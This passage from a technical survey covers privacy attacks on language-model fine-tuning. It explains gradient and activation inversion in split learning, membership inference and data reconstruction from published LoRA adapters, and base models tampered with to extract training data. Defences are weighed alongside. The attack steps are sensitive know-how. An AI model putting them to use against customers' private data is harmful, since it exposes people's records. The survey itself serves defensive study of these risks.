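The gradient the customer sends is the average of all the vocabulary's vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the vector of the token that actually came next. A provider with a copy of the output layer can compute the average. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The average is (0.75, 0.5). If the customer sends the gradient (0.75, −0.5), the provider subtracts it from the average and gets (0, 1), so the next token was the second one. When the customer also runs a few blocks before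 the output layer, the provider can't recover the token by simple subtraction and has to search for text that fits the gradient.

### BiSR

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, built an attack called BiSR that uses both messages. The attacker is an honest-but-curious provider. It has the pretrained weights of the customer's layers but not the fine-tuned versions, and it works in three stages:

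- The provider runs other text through its copy of the first layers and trains a small network to turn the activations back into tokens. Applied to the customer's activations, this network produces a first draft of the text.
- The provider adjusts the draft until the gradient it would cause in the last layers matches the one the customer sent.
- The provider adjusts the draft again until its activations match the customer's.

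The tests on Llama 2 7B used a split after the sixth block and batches of two texts. Chen and colleagues scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. BiSR scored 92.6 on programming code, 95.8 and 96.0 on two sets of questions and answers, 98.5 on Wikipedia text and 99.6 on news articles. The news score overstates the attack's strength, because the provider's network had trained on a version of the same news collection with names and other sensitive details replaced. The score on code is more informative, because code looks so unlike news that the first draft scored only 65.1, and the two matching stages raised that to 92.6. TAG, the older gradient-matching attack, scored between 74 and 85 on the same five datasets.

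BiSR depends on the customer's layers staying close to their public starting weights during fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers first trained the customer's layers on other data for up to 24,000 steps. The attack did no worse, scoring 93.2 without the extra training and 95.1 after 24,000 steps. It scored 96.5 when the customer used the layers of Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama 2, and the provider had only the original Llama 2 weights.

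An obvious defence is to add noise to the activations before sending them. Chen and colleagues measured how much this degrades the model using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. With noise that left perplexity at 31.8, the best version of the attack still scored 76.3. With noise that raised perplexity to 269, which ruins the model, that version scored 56.4. It skipped the activation-matching stage and relied on the gradient, to which this defence adds no noise.

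*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why adding noise to the activations gives a poor trade-off between privacy and model quality for language models. The provider can run its own copy of the last layers on the activations it is about to return and predict the next token. Because the customer is trying to improve this same model, noise that makes the provider's predictions fail also makes the training fail.

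Their alternative, PrivPair, gives the customer a pair of small networks, trained beforehand on public text. One distorts the activations before they leave the customer, and the other repairs what the provider sends back. The provider doesn't have the repairing network, so it can no longer decode the activations well with its copy of the last layers. The provider also has to keep its own layers frozen, since training them on distorted input would spoil them for normal use. Jin and colleagues report strong protection with a modest loss of quality. But the customer still sends back a gradient computed from the true next tokens, which contains the same −u_next term, so the design has to withstand gradient attacks as well as direct decoding.

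### What the gradient adds

BiSR needed a trained network and hundreds of rounds of adjustment. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) got similar results from GPT-2 with much simpler tools. The attacker runs 32 short public passages through the downloadable GPT-2 weights and fits a linear map from activations back to tokens. The map gives a shortlist of 32 tokens for each position in the private text. The attacker then builds the text from left to right, keeping the two partial texts whose recomputed activations best match the observed ones. An attacker who also has the gradients uses them to choose half of each shortlist.

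With the model split after its sixth layer, the activations alone were enough to recover 94.2% of the tokens. Adding the gradients raised this to 97.4%, and raised the share of 32-token passages recovered without error from 13.7% to 37.8%. Most of the larger increase for passages arises because every token in a passage must be right. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 32 tokens right would be 0.942³², or about 15%, without the gradients and 0.974³², or about 43%, with them.

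Politis and Pappas split the model in two and treat the attacker as someone watching the traffic. A provider that ran the whole second half and computed the loss would already have the text.

The same effect can make a weak defence look strong. In one test, the customer mixed each activation with one from earlier training text in a three-to-one ratio. The attacker rebuilt at most 1.5% of the passages exactly but still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens, including about half to two thirds of the names and around 95% of the numbers. The mixing also raised perplexity by 27% to 32%. Leaking most of the words and nearly all the numbers in a medical letter is still a serious breach, so a count of exact copies is a poor measure of safety.

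How much leaks also depends on the kind of text. In further tests, *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) used the linear map without the search and recovered 63% of the tokens in Wikipedia text, 65% in code and 100% in synthetic clinical notes. The notes came from templates, so the perfect score is weak evidence about real medical records, but it may be more relevant to forms and standard letters, which have much the same regularity.

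The exposure continues after training, because a customer who keeps using the split model sends new activations for every prompt and every word of the answer. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) describes an attack on this stage that targets both prompts and answers without using gradients. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) reports that an attack much simpler than earlier ones can match the best of them at recovering prompts.

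### Offsite-tuning

A customer can avoid this constant traffic by training entirely on its own machines, but then it needs a model to train. In *Offsite-Tuning*, Xiao, Lin and Han (2023) proposed that the provider send a degraded copy of its model. The provider keeps the first two and last two layers intact and compresses everything between them, mainly by dropping layers at regular intervals. The customer trains the four intact layers on its own data, with the compressed middle frozen, and returns them to the provider, which puts them into the full model. The paper calls the trained layers an adapter, but they are whole layers, not the small matrices used in LoRA.

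The stand-in must be good enough that layers trained on it also work in the real model. But if it is too good, the provider has in effect given its model away, and the customer has no reason to return the trained layers. The design succeeds only when the returned layers perform clearly better in the full model than in the stand-in, and nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

These are accuracies for GPT2-XL, a model with 48 layers, of which the stand-in's middle part kept 16:

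| Test | Full model, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned stand-in | Returned layers in full model | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 23.0% | 24.0% | 28.2% | 30.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 25.1% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 30.0% |
| HellaSwag | 40.0% | 35.8% | 41.6% | 40.7% |
| SciQ | 83.2% | 92.7% | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| WebQuestions | 1.5% | 18.9% | 19.9% | 26.4% |

The results on OpenBookQA and ARC Challenge show the intended pattern, but on SciQ and WebQuestions a customer would lose at most one point by keeping the stand-in. On WebQuestions, offsite-tuning also fell well short of ordinary fine-tuning, so it worked poorly for both the provider and the customer.

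The provider can improve the stand-in by distillation, which trains its middle layers to imitate the original ones. For GPT2-XL on Wikipedia text, distillation lowered the final model's perplexity from 19.7 to 14.9, close to the 13.6 of ordinary fine-tuning. It also lowered the stand-in's own perplexity from 30.5 to 17.6, so the stand-in's disadvantage relative to the final model shrank from 10.8 points to 2.7. *GradOT* (2025), a later version of the method, makes this trade-off between a better final model and a weaker stand-in an adjustable setting in its compression formula.

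The gap almost disappeared with image models. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories, the stand-in for the model EVA reached 93.3% accuracy, while the full model with the returned layers reached 94.2%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too easy for the larger model to show an advantage.

A stand-in can score poorly and still reveal much of the model. Xiao and colleagues made one for OPT-6.7B, which has 32 layers, by dropping layers without distillation. The customer received 22 of the original layers with their exact weights, 18 from the middle and the four trainable ones. The fine-tuned stand-in scored 74.7% on SciQ, against 91.9% for the full model, but a customer could try to train replacements for the missing ten layers. The researchers write that they have not ruled out leaks of the model or the data.

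Offsite-tuning protects the customer's data clearly better than split fine-tuning does. The provider receives no activations or per-step gradients during training, only the finished layers, much like a single federated update after a very long round. This protection ends when the customer starts using the model. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the provider then runs the whole model, so it handles the customer's prompts. The paper proposes keeping the trained layers with the customer and using the provider's middle layers, with some added perturbation, but this means the two again exchange activations, as in a split model.

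Customers also need hardware to do their own training. Offsite-tuning combined with LoRA made training GPT2-XL 6.5 times as fast as full fine-tuning and cut peak memory from about 40 GB to 7 GB. But for a model the size of GPT-3, a stand-in with a third of the middle layers would still be far too big for most customers to run.

### Hiding the labels

Some customers care more about keeping their labels private than their text. For example, a bank might train a model on public social media pages, using its own records about the people who wrote them as labels. *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this case called P³EFT. The customer sends the inputs and the current LoRA weights to the provider, which returns the model's activations. The customer uses its own small output layer to predict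 a label from these activations, then computes the loss and sends back its gradient with respect to the activations. The provider uses this to compute the gradient for the LoRA weights.

If the gradients are unprotected, the provider can infer the labels from them. Examples with the same label produce similar gradients, so a standard clustering program can group the examples by label. The provider then only has to work out which label each group has.

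P³EFT can hide the gradients because the backward pass is linear in them. For given inputs and weights, the provider multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix. Suppose the true gradient is (0.5, −1). The customer picks a large random vector, say (40, 70), adds it to the gradient to get (40.5, 69), and subtracts it from the gradient to get (−39.5, −71). The customer sends each result to a different provider. Neither looks like the true gradient, but their average is exactly (0.5, −1), so averaging the providers' answers gives exactly what the customer needs and adds no error to the training.

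A provider that receives both vectors can average them too, so the customer splits the gradient into several vectors that add up to it only when each is multiplied by a secret coefficient. How well this works against a single provider is less certain. In the published test of the gradients, a classifier given one of the two vectors did no better than guessing, with at most 50.4% accuracy. A provider with both vectors would know that some combination of them gives the true gradient. If the same coefficients apply to a whole batch, the provider could in principle try different ratios until the examples formed neat clusters.

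The activations also leak, because training gradually pushes examples with different labels apart. To counter this, the customer trains two LoRA adapters, mixes their outputs with secret weights, and penalises each adapter if it makes the labels predictable by itself. Zmushko and colleagues measured the remaining leak by the most successful of several attacks at any point in training, where 50 is roughly what guessing achieves with two labels. On Llama 2 7B, the results were mixed:

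| Test | Method | Accuracy | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | Ordinary LoRA | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| | P³EFT | 95.8 | 68.9 |
| | Customer's output layer only | 94.6 | 59.1 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | Ordinary LoRA | 95.0 | 85.5 |
| | P³EFT | 94.7 | 62.9 |
| | Customer's output layer only | 77.0 | 53.3 |

In the third method, the customer trains no adapter, so the provider never receives a gradient. On SST-2, this method came within 1.2 points of P³EFT and leaked less. On QNLI, P³EFT was worth using because it kept nearly all of the 18 points that the adapter added.

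The provider still receives every input in readable form and the LoRA weights at every step. It may be able to work out the gradient from two successive sets of weights, so Zmushko and colleagues suggest alternating between providers or using trusted hardware. The method also doesn't help a customer who is training a model to write, because the labels are then the input text shifted by one token, and the provider already has that text.

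Cryptographic protocols can compute on inputs that the provider can't read. They are designed to protect both sides, but they reveal some intermediate values, such as the model's output scores, to the customer. *VeilTune* (2026) shows that a customer can use these values to copy an adapter that the provider meant to keep private, without breaking the protocols' security proofs. On RTE, the hardest of four tasks, the copies gave the same answers as the original on 83% to 93% of test inputs.

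### Trusted hardware

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts with keys that the machine's operator never has. Attestation lets a customer check the enclave remotely. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer sends its data only if the fingerprint matches that of the program it agreed to. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs extend this protection to the GPUs and the links between them. The provider's machines do all the training, but its staff can't read the text, activations or gradients.

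The slowdown from confidential computing is now moderate. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same training jobs with and without it on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. A step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. A model of similar size that uses only some of its parameters for each token slowed by 11%. With 8-bit arithmetic, the first model slowed by 24%. Nearly all the extra time went on encrypting traffic between the GPUs, while the calculations ran at full speed. The overhead for running a finished model was only 1% to 3% when the software was well configured. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, had found an overhead of 4% to 8% on the older H100.

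Asad and Grunseid measured the protection's performance overhead but assumed it was secure. They used a single machine, and the protected mode blocks the fast direct path between GPUs in different machines, so larger jobs could slow down considerably more. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls training large models inside an enclave impractical, which seems too pessimistic for models that fit on one such machine, especially with LoRA. It proposes training on ordinary hardware and using enclaves afterwards to recompute and check parts of the work. This can catch a provider that skipped some of the training, but it doesn't hide the data.

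A customer who relies on an enclave has to trust its manufacturer and know that the approved program doesn't copy the data out. If both conditions hold, the enclave is the only one of these designs that lets the provider do all the training without receiving either the text or readable messages computed from it. But the enclave doesn't limit what the trained adapter leaks. With the same data and settings, training inside an enclave produces the same kind of adapter as training outside, and anyone who downloads it can attack it in the same ways. Attestation could help with this only by proving that the training program took steps to limit the leak, such as adding noise.

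## What does a finished adapter reveal about its training data?

Someone who downloads a published adapter gets the result of a whole training run but none of the updates that produced it. There seems to be no published method for working back from that result to the training texts. An attacker can still infer facts about the dataset, test whether it contained a given record, and sometimes recover much of a text that the adapter was trained to repeat.

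### From one gradient to a finished adapter

Suppose the customer's adapter was trained with plain gradient descent. At each step, A moves by −η times its gradient, γBᵀG. Adding up all the steps gives

A_end − A_start = −ηγ Σ_s Σ_t (B_sᵀδ_st) x_stᵀ

where s runs over the training steps and t over the tokens in each batch. LoRA normally leaves the embedding table frozen, so in the first layer each row of the change in A is still a weighted sum of real training inputs, just as in a single gradient.

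This fact is little use to an attacker because A has only r rows. If a rank-16 adapter is trained on 10,000 news items of 50 tokens each, each of its 16 rows is a different weighted sum over half a million tokens. Even if each repeated word counts only once, the dataset has thousands of distinct inputs, and the span test can handle at most 16.

The attacker may not know the change in A either. Training normally starts from a random A, and the published file contains only the final one. Someone with the training code and the random seed could regenerate the starting values, but an outsider usually has neither. B starts at zero, so its final value equals its total change. However, B is built from error signals rather than inputs. Near the model's output, those signals depend on the tokens that came next in the training text, so B holds at best an imprecise record of the words in the answers.

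Adam breaks the relation itself, as it does for federated updates. In the earlier two-token example at rank 1, A's gradient was the row (−1, 2, 1.5), which lies on the plane a + 2b = 2c that contains both inputs, since −1 + 4 = 3. Adam's first step divides each entry by its absolute value, giving (−1, 1, 1). This new row no longer lies on the plane, because the left side of the equation is 1 and the right side is 2.

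Exact inversion therefore doesn't carry over to finished adapters. But an outsider who has the adapter and the public base model can run the model on any text with and without the adapter and compare the results, which a federated server has less reason to do. Most of the successful attacks rely on this comparison.

### Size, subject and mixture

An attacker can estimate the size of a training dataset from an adapter's weights alone. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) trained more than 2,000 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion on image sets of known size. When the number of training steps is fixed, a model trained on fewer images repeats each one more often, so it overfits more and the product BA ends up larger. Their method, DSiRe, measures the strength of BA in each of its r independent directions (its singular values). For each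 layer of an unknown adapter, it finds the known adapter with the most similar singular values, then takes the most common dataset size among these matches as its estimate.

For sets of one to six images, DSiRe's estimate was off by 0.36 images on average and exactly right 69% of the time. It was right 92% of the time when the possible sizes were 1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000, which are easier to tell apart. The attacker doesn't need many adapters for comparison, since about 30 were enough for 86% accuracy on sets of 1 to 50 images.

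These results depend on the attacker knowing the training recipe. The unknown adapters came from the same recipe as the known ones, and a customer who trained for longer or with a higher learning rate would presumably also end up with larger weights. Flipping images horizontally during training, a common way to augment a small dataset, cut the method's accuracy from 86% to 60%. Salama and colleagues tested only image models, so its accuracy on text adapters is unknown.

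The weights also hold some information about what the training data were about. An attacker trying to read it must account for the fact that different pairs of B and A can represent the same adapter. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA unchanged. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, avoid this problem by converting each adapter into the singular values and directions of BA. They then train a small network on adapters with known training data and use it to predict attributes of the data behind new ones.

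They score the predictions by AUC, the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC was 0.90 for facial features in celebrity photographs and 0.74 for the traits of birds. It was 0.61 for emotions in short online comments, the only test of this kind on text. That is a weak signal, but the weights of text adapters are clearly readable to some extent, since the same method predicted how well adapters would score on a set of school science questions to within about a third of a percentage point.

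With samples from the same sources as the training data, an attacker can estimate how much of the data came from each. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on known mixtures of text categories, such as four kinds of news. Their attack works like this:

1. Draw a straight line from the base model's weights to the fine-tuned model's weights, and take 15 points along it as substitutes for the missing checkpoints.
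2. At each point, compute how far a training step on each sample would move the model towards the final weights.
3. Average the results for each category. A category that made up much of the training data should pull harder in the right direction.
4. Convert the averages into proportions, either with a simple formula or with a small network trained on mixtures of the attacker's own.

The best version of WARP was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per category on BERT and 10.4 on GPT-2. Guessing equal shares gave an error of 15.4 points. A simpler method, which counted the samples whose loss had dropped sharply during fine-tuning, had errors of 6.3 and 14.1 points. It beat WARP on two of the four BERT datasets, which means that much of the information about category shares can be recovered without using geometry.

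Huang and colleagues trained all the weights and did not test LoRA adapters. It should be possible to run the attack on an adapter, because γBA is exactly the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, but restricting that difference to r directions may weaken the signal.

### Membership and the public base model

The loss test for membership can fail because some texts are easier to predict than others. Suppose a clinic's fine-tuned model has a loss of 2.5 on a letter full of rare drug names that was in the training data, and 1.2 on a routine appointment reminder that wasn't. The loss test would wrongly pick the reminder as the more likely training text. Comparing each loss with the base model's loss on the same text can correct this. If the base model's losses were 3.0 and 1.4, fine-tuning lowered the loss by 0.5 on the letter and only 0.2 on the reminder, so the letter is correctly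 identified as the more likely training text.

An adapter only works with its base model, so anyone who can use a published adapter can also make this comparison. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) focuses on it. In the paper's threat model, a customer fine-tunes a well-known public model with LoRA on private data and publishes the adapter. The attacker downloads both the model and the adapter, and can compute losses, token probabilities and gradients on any text. The attacker has a candidate record but doesn't know the training settings or even the subject of the dataset, and can't tamper with the base model or the data.

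Ran and colleagues tried fifteen attacks on adapters for GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. They trained each adapter on 10,000 news items from AG News, 10,000 chatbot conversations from OpenAssistant, or 8,000 medical exam questions from MedQA. They tested each attack on 512 training records and 512 other records from the same source. Using the same source matters because several earlier studies of pretraining data took the two groups from different periods, so an attacker could tell them apart without using the model.

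The best attack on Llama 2 was a version of Min-K%++. This test looks only at the tokens that the model found least likely and compares each one's log-probability with the average and spread over the whole vocabulary at that position. The attacker computes the score with and without the adapter and takes the difference. These are the AUCs for Llama 2 after three passes over the data:

| Test | AG News | OpenAssistant | MedQA |
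|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.648 | 0.530 | 0.600 |
| Loss, compared with base model | 0.705 | 0.583 | 0.609 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| Min-K%++, compared with base model | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |

The adapters had a rank of only 4, at which the span test on a single gradient would fail for any sentence longer than about four words. The finished adapters still revealed a lot about membership in the training data. A low rank evidently doesn't protect against this attack, which doesn't need to separate the contributions of individual tokens.

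The public base model was also a better reference than models the researchers fine-tuned on similar news, and an attacker can get it for free. Smaller models leaked less, with a best AUC on AG News of 0.60 for GPT-2 XL and 0.72 for Pythia. Leakage increased with more training, and after ten passes over the training data the best AUC for Llama 2 approached 1. Ran and colleagues base their main results on three passes because the models still performed well on new data at that point, so a sensible customer might stop there.

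An AUC of 0.775 is enough to show a leak but may not be enough to expose an individual. Ran and colleagues don't report how many members the attacks find at a very low false alarm rate, and with 512 non-members they couldn't have measured a rate of 0.01%. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.775 would mean catching roughly 10% of members at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 0.4% at a rate of 0.01%. In the earlier example of 1,000 clinic letters among 100,000, the attacker would flag about 100 members and 990 other letters at the 1% rate, or about 4 members and 10 other letters at the 0.01% rate.

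The risk is greater for someone with many records in the dataset. Under the same assumption, and if the errors were independent, averaging the scores of ten records would raise the AUC from 0.775 to about 0.99. An attacker can therefore tell much more easily whether a company trained on a particular author's articles, or on one patient's whole file, than whether it trained on a single letter.

### Four defences against membership inference

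Ran and colleagues tested four defences on Llama 2:

- **Dropout** in the adapter at a rate of 95%, far above the usual 10% or so, cut the best AUC on AG News by 0.154 with little loss of quality. At 99%, the AUC on OpenAssistant fell to 0.543, but the model got noticeably worse.
- **Weight decay** penalises large weights. It changed the AUC by less than 0.01, so it gave no protection.
- **Leaving out some layers** also helped. Without adapters on two of the matrices in each feed-forward block (the "up" and "gate" matrices), the best AUCs fell to between 0.62 and 0.65. Quality hardly changed on news and conversations but fell somewhat on medical questions.
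- **Differential privacy**, which limits each example's influence and adds noise, brought every attack close to guessing. At an epsilon of 10, the weakest guarantee they tried, no AUC was above 0.54. The loss on new data rose by between 0.04 and 0.14, and training took 7 to 31 times as long, which they consider impractical.

Dropout and leaving out layers are practical for most customers to try, but they only reduce the leak and don't guarantee protection against a better attack. Differential privacy does limit what an attacker can learn, whatever the attack.

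### Finding a substitute for the data

A competitor may only want data that would produce an equally good model, even if it differs from the data the company used. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows how to pick such data from public text. Its method, SELECT, first has the fine-tuned model label a large set of documents. For each document, it computes the change that training on it would make to the model's last layer. It then picks documents one at a time so that their combined changes point from the base model's weights towards the fine-tuned ones.

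In the main test, the attacker chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which came from the real training data, and trained a new GPT-2 model on them. On AG News, where the task is to sort news into four categories, the new model reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% using randomly chosen passages and 88% for the original model. The substitute data worked less well on two other tasks. On DBpedia, which has 14 categories, the new model reached 60%, compared with 40% using random passages and 88% for the original. On film reviews, it reached 64%, compared with 55% using random passages and 81% for the original.

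The method also worked for a model trained to continue web documents from the MSMARCO collection. With Llama 3.2 3B, selected data gave a perplexity of 2.3, compared with 3.3 for random data and 2.0 for the original model. But on the 1B version, choosing the text that was easiest for the model to predict did almost as well as SELECT, with a perplexity of 2.63 against 2.61.

The documents SELECT chose were useful for training but resembled the original data hardly more than random documents did. In the MSMARCO test, both sets shared about 85% of their vocabulary with the original data, and a measure of difference in meaning was 1.331 for the random documents and 1.329 for SELECT's. The leak therefore threatens a company's investment in its dataset more than the privacy of anyone in it. However, if the public collection contains the real training data, an attacker may be able to locate some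 of it, because SELECT did better as the share of real examples among the candidates grew.

Morris and colleagues didn't test LoRA. Their version uses the change in the last layer, which many LoRA setups leave frozen, so an attacker would have to compute the steps for the layers the adapter does change.

### Recovering documents from adapters

The most striking recovery of text involves agent skills, which are documents that give an AI agent instructions for a kind of task, such as reviewing code. Some developers turn these documents into adapters so that the agent doesn't have to read them each time. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the document from the adapter and its base model, Qwen3-8B.

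Their best method, the Executing Writer, attaches the adapter to the base model, adds a second small adapter, and prompts the combined model to write the document. The researchers trained the second adapter on 11,000 pairs of documents and adapters, keeping each pair's adapter fixed. The second adapter learned a general way to make an adapted model write down what it has stored, and the researchers then applied it to adapters for documents outside its training set.

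A judge model scored each result by the share of the original document's key instructions it contained. This score alone could be misleading, because a fluent model can guess much of what any document on code review would contain. Swadha and colleagues therefore repeated each test with an adapter for a different document, which should make the score drop sharply if the method recovers information from the adapter.

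The control exposed one method that didn't work. A network that translated the adapter's weights directly into a prompt for a writer recovered 22.7% of the instructions with the right adapter and 22.5% with the wrong one, so it was guessing. The Executing Writer recovered 39% to 44% with the right adapter and less than 2% with the wrong one. How much it recovered depended heavily on how the adapter had been made:

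| Adapter | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by a network trained to store documents | 44% | 1.3% |
| Generated by a version further trained for agent tasks | 39% | 1.5% |
| Trained to recite one document, rank 16 | 80–84% | 9–13% |
| Trained to recite one document, rank 64 | 90–93% | 9–13% |
| Trained only on answers that the document had shaped | 1–2% | 8% |

The first two rows use 37 test documents. The others use 41 from a public benchmark, whose documents share more standard wording, which is why scores with the wrong adapter are higher there. A second judge gave higher scores, about 60% for the first two figures, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. About 39% of what the Executing Writer produced in the first two tests had no support in the original. One recovered document for a programming library kept the structure and most of the code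 but changed a function's name and dropped a method. Another included a tier of instructions that was not in the original.

For the last row, the base model answered requests with the document in its prompt, and the researchers trained an adapter to give the same answers without it. The document was never a training target. The adapters still learned from it, restoring about half of the improvement that the document gave on test tasks. But the Executing Writer had been trained only on adapters that stored their documents, and it recovered almost nothing from these adapters. In a smaller experiment, a writer trained on 45 behavioural adapters recovered about 7%.

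Swadha and colleagues then gave an AI agent access to both the base model and the adapted model to find situations where they acted differently and write down the rule. In one of their tests, a text-based household game, the agent's instructions recovered up to 71% of the adapter's benefit. But an agent that practised the game without the adapter recovered 75%, because the adapter had learned sensible play that the agent could work out for itself.

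The agent did learn something from the adapter when the behaviour was arbitrary. The researchers trained two adapters with a hidden habit, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent stated the right rule in 10 of 12 attempts and never stated the wrong one. A company's unusual pricing rule or internal naming convention could leak in the same way, even if no document in the training data described it.

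An ordinary fine-tuning job lies between these cases. Training usually computes the loss only on the answers, so when a clinic trains a model to write letters, the letters are the training targets, as in the recitation tests. If the letters appear only in the prompts, the job is closer to the case in the last row. But each recitation adapter trained on a single document until it could reproduce every token, whereas an ordinary job passes a few times over thousands of examples, so the 80% to 93% recovered from those adapters is best read as an upper limit for ordinary jobs.

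### What an endpoint reveals

A customer can prevent most of these attacks by keeping the weights private and offering only an endpoint, because outsiders then can't compute gradients or inspect BA. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied what an attacker could still extract. They assume that the attacker knows all or part of either an instruction or its answer from the training data and wants the other. The endpoint must also return the probabilities of the tokens it generates, which 13 of the 14 providers they examined offered or planned to offer.

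Prompting a fine-tuned model with its training instructions doesn't work well as a way to recover the original answers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a set of instructions and answers, then gave it 10,000 of the training instructions. No response matched the original answer exactly. When they supplied the correct answer up to some point, the model predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time. Part of that accuracy comes from the ordinary predictability of text. Exact copies are still rare because the errors add up over a long answer. If errors were independent, the chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right would be 0.83⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. One wrong word early on, such as opening with "Here's" instead of the first line of code, also makes the rest of the answer diverge from the original.

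Their attack looks for the places where this may have happened:

1. Get the model's normal answer and mark up to ten tokens to which it gave a probability below 0.8.
2. At each of these, force the second most likely token and let the model continue.
3. Do the same with a base model.
4. Of the fine-tuned model's answers, keep the one closest to the base model's answers and the one most unlike its own alternatives.

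The last step is included because the first answer may capture examples the model learned poorly, and the second may capture those it learned very well. On average, the attack improved on repeated plain queries by about 10%, a modest gain for an attacker who already knows part of each example. Li and colleagues trained all of the model's weights and left LoRA out of their study because, they argued, it absorbs less knowledge.

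### LoRA and verbatim memorisation

*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that LoRA models reproduce less of their training data. The researchers mixed real medical records, stripped of identifying details, into sets of medical questions and answers, and repeated 30% of the records ten times. Three simulated institutions then trained a shared model for five rounds. To measure memorisation, the researchers gave the model between 10 and 500 tokens of a record and checked whether it produced the next 50.

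LoRA reduced this kind of memorisation by up to a factor of ten compared with full fine-tuning, with little loss of accuracy on medical questions. It also helped when one party trained on all the data, which is closer to hosted fine-tuning. The benefit varied and was smaller for Mistral 7B than for Llama 2 7B. Some memorisation always remained, and in the single-party tests even the lowest rate was more than ten times the same models' rate before fine-tuning.

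This finding is compatible with the membership results because the two studies measure different things. Suppose a base model gives each of the next 50 tokens in a record a probability of 0.5, and fine-tuning raises this to 0.55. The model is now 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely to produce the whole passage. Someone who already has the record and can compare the two models would see a clear signal. But the probability of producing the passage is still only 0.55⁵⁰, about 1 in 10 trillion, so the model would almost never recite it. LoRA can greatly reduce recitation and still leave probability shifts large enough for membership inference. Ran and colleagues didn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether LoRA also reduces those shifts.

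The recovered skill documents don't contradict the finding either. They show that small adapters have ample room to store text. In Swadha and colleagues' tests, a rank-16 adapter learned a 1,451-token document verbatim after 25 training steps. LoRA memorises less than full fine-tuning under the same training, but enough repetition overcomes this. Bossy and colleagues likewise found much more memorisation of repeated records. A customer can therefore lower the risk by removing duplicates and stopping after a few passes, although the AUC of 0.775 came from a model trained for only three passes.

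## How can a dishonest publisher or contributor make the leak worse?

The attacks on finished adapters all started from a base model and a dataset that no one had tampered with. An attacker who can influence either one before training can recover far more.

In hosted fine-tuning, the equivalent of a malicious federated server is a dishonest publisher of the base model or of an adapter that the customer trains further. The provider could tamper too, but it already has the data. The equivalent of a dishonest client, who joins federated training to attack the other participants, is a dishonest contributor to a shared dataset, such as a user whose chats a company adds to its training file.

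A publisher has less access than a federated server. The server can change the model in every round and inspect every update. The publisher can tamper with the model only once, before training starts. Afterwards it sees at most the finished weights, and often it can only query the model through an endpoint.

### Tampered models with visible updates

In the UTR attack, dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient usually gave a mixture of several tokens. *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a malicious server can prevent this mixing. Its attack, PEFTLeak, targets image models with bottleneck adapters. These models cut each image into square patches, which serve as tokens.

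The server gives the neurons in an adapter increasing thresholds. Suppose one neuron responds to patches that score above 0.4 on some measure, and the next to patches that score above 0.5. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only the contribution of patches that score between 0.4 and 0.5. If exactly one patch falls in that range, the division recovers it.

An adapter with 64 neurons has only 63 such gaps, too few for a large batch. The server therefore also alters the frozen layers to pass the patches along unchanged, so that each adapter in the model can cover a different range of scores. PEFTLeak recovered 110 of the 128 patches (85.9%) from 32 small images, and 72.6% of the patches from 128 images. Narrower adapters only slowed the attack. With eight neurons per adapter, the server recovered one of an image's four patches in the first round and all four after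 five rounds, because it could move the thresholds each round.

LoRA's matrices have no biases or activation functions, so the ladder doesn't work on them. MineGrad, which Sami and colleagues designed for LoRA, exploits the fact that each row of A's gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs. The server arranges the model so that one token's weight in that sum is far larger than all the others. (Sami and colleagues multiply the matrices in the opposite order, so they call this matrix B and describe its columns.)

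Take the earlier inputs (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) with a rank-1 adapter. In the honest model, their weights were −0.5 and 2, and the only row was (−1, 2, 1.5), which resembles neither input. If the server makes the weights 100 and 1, the row becomes

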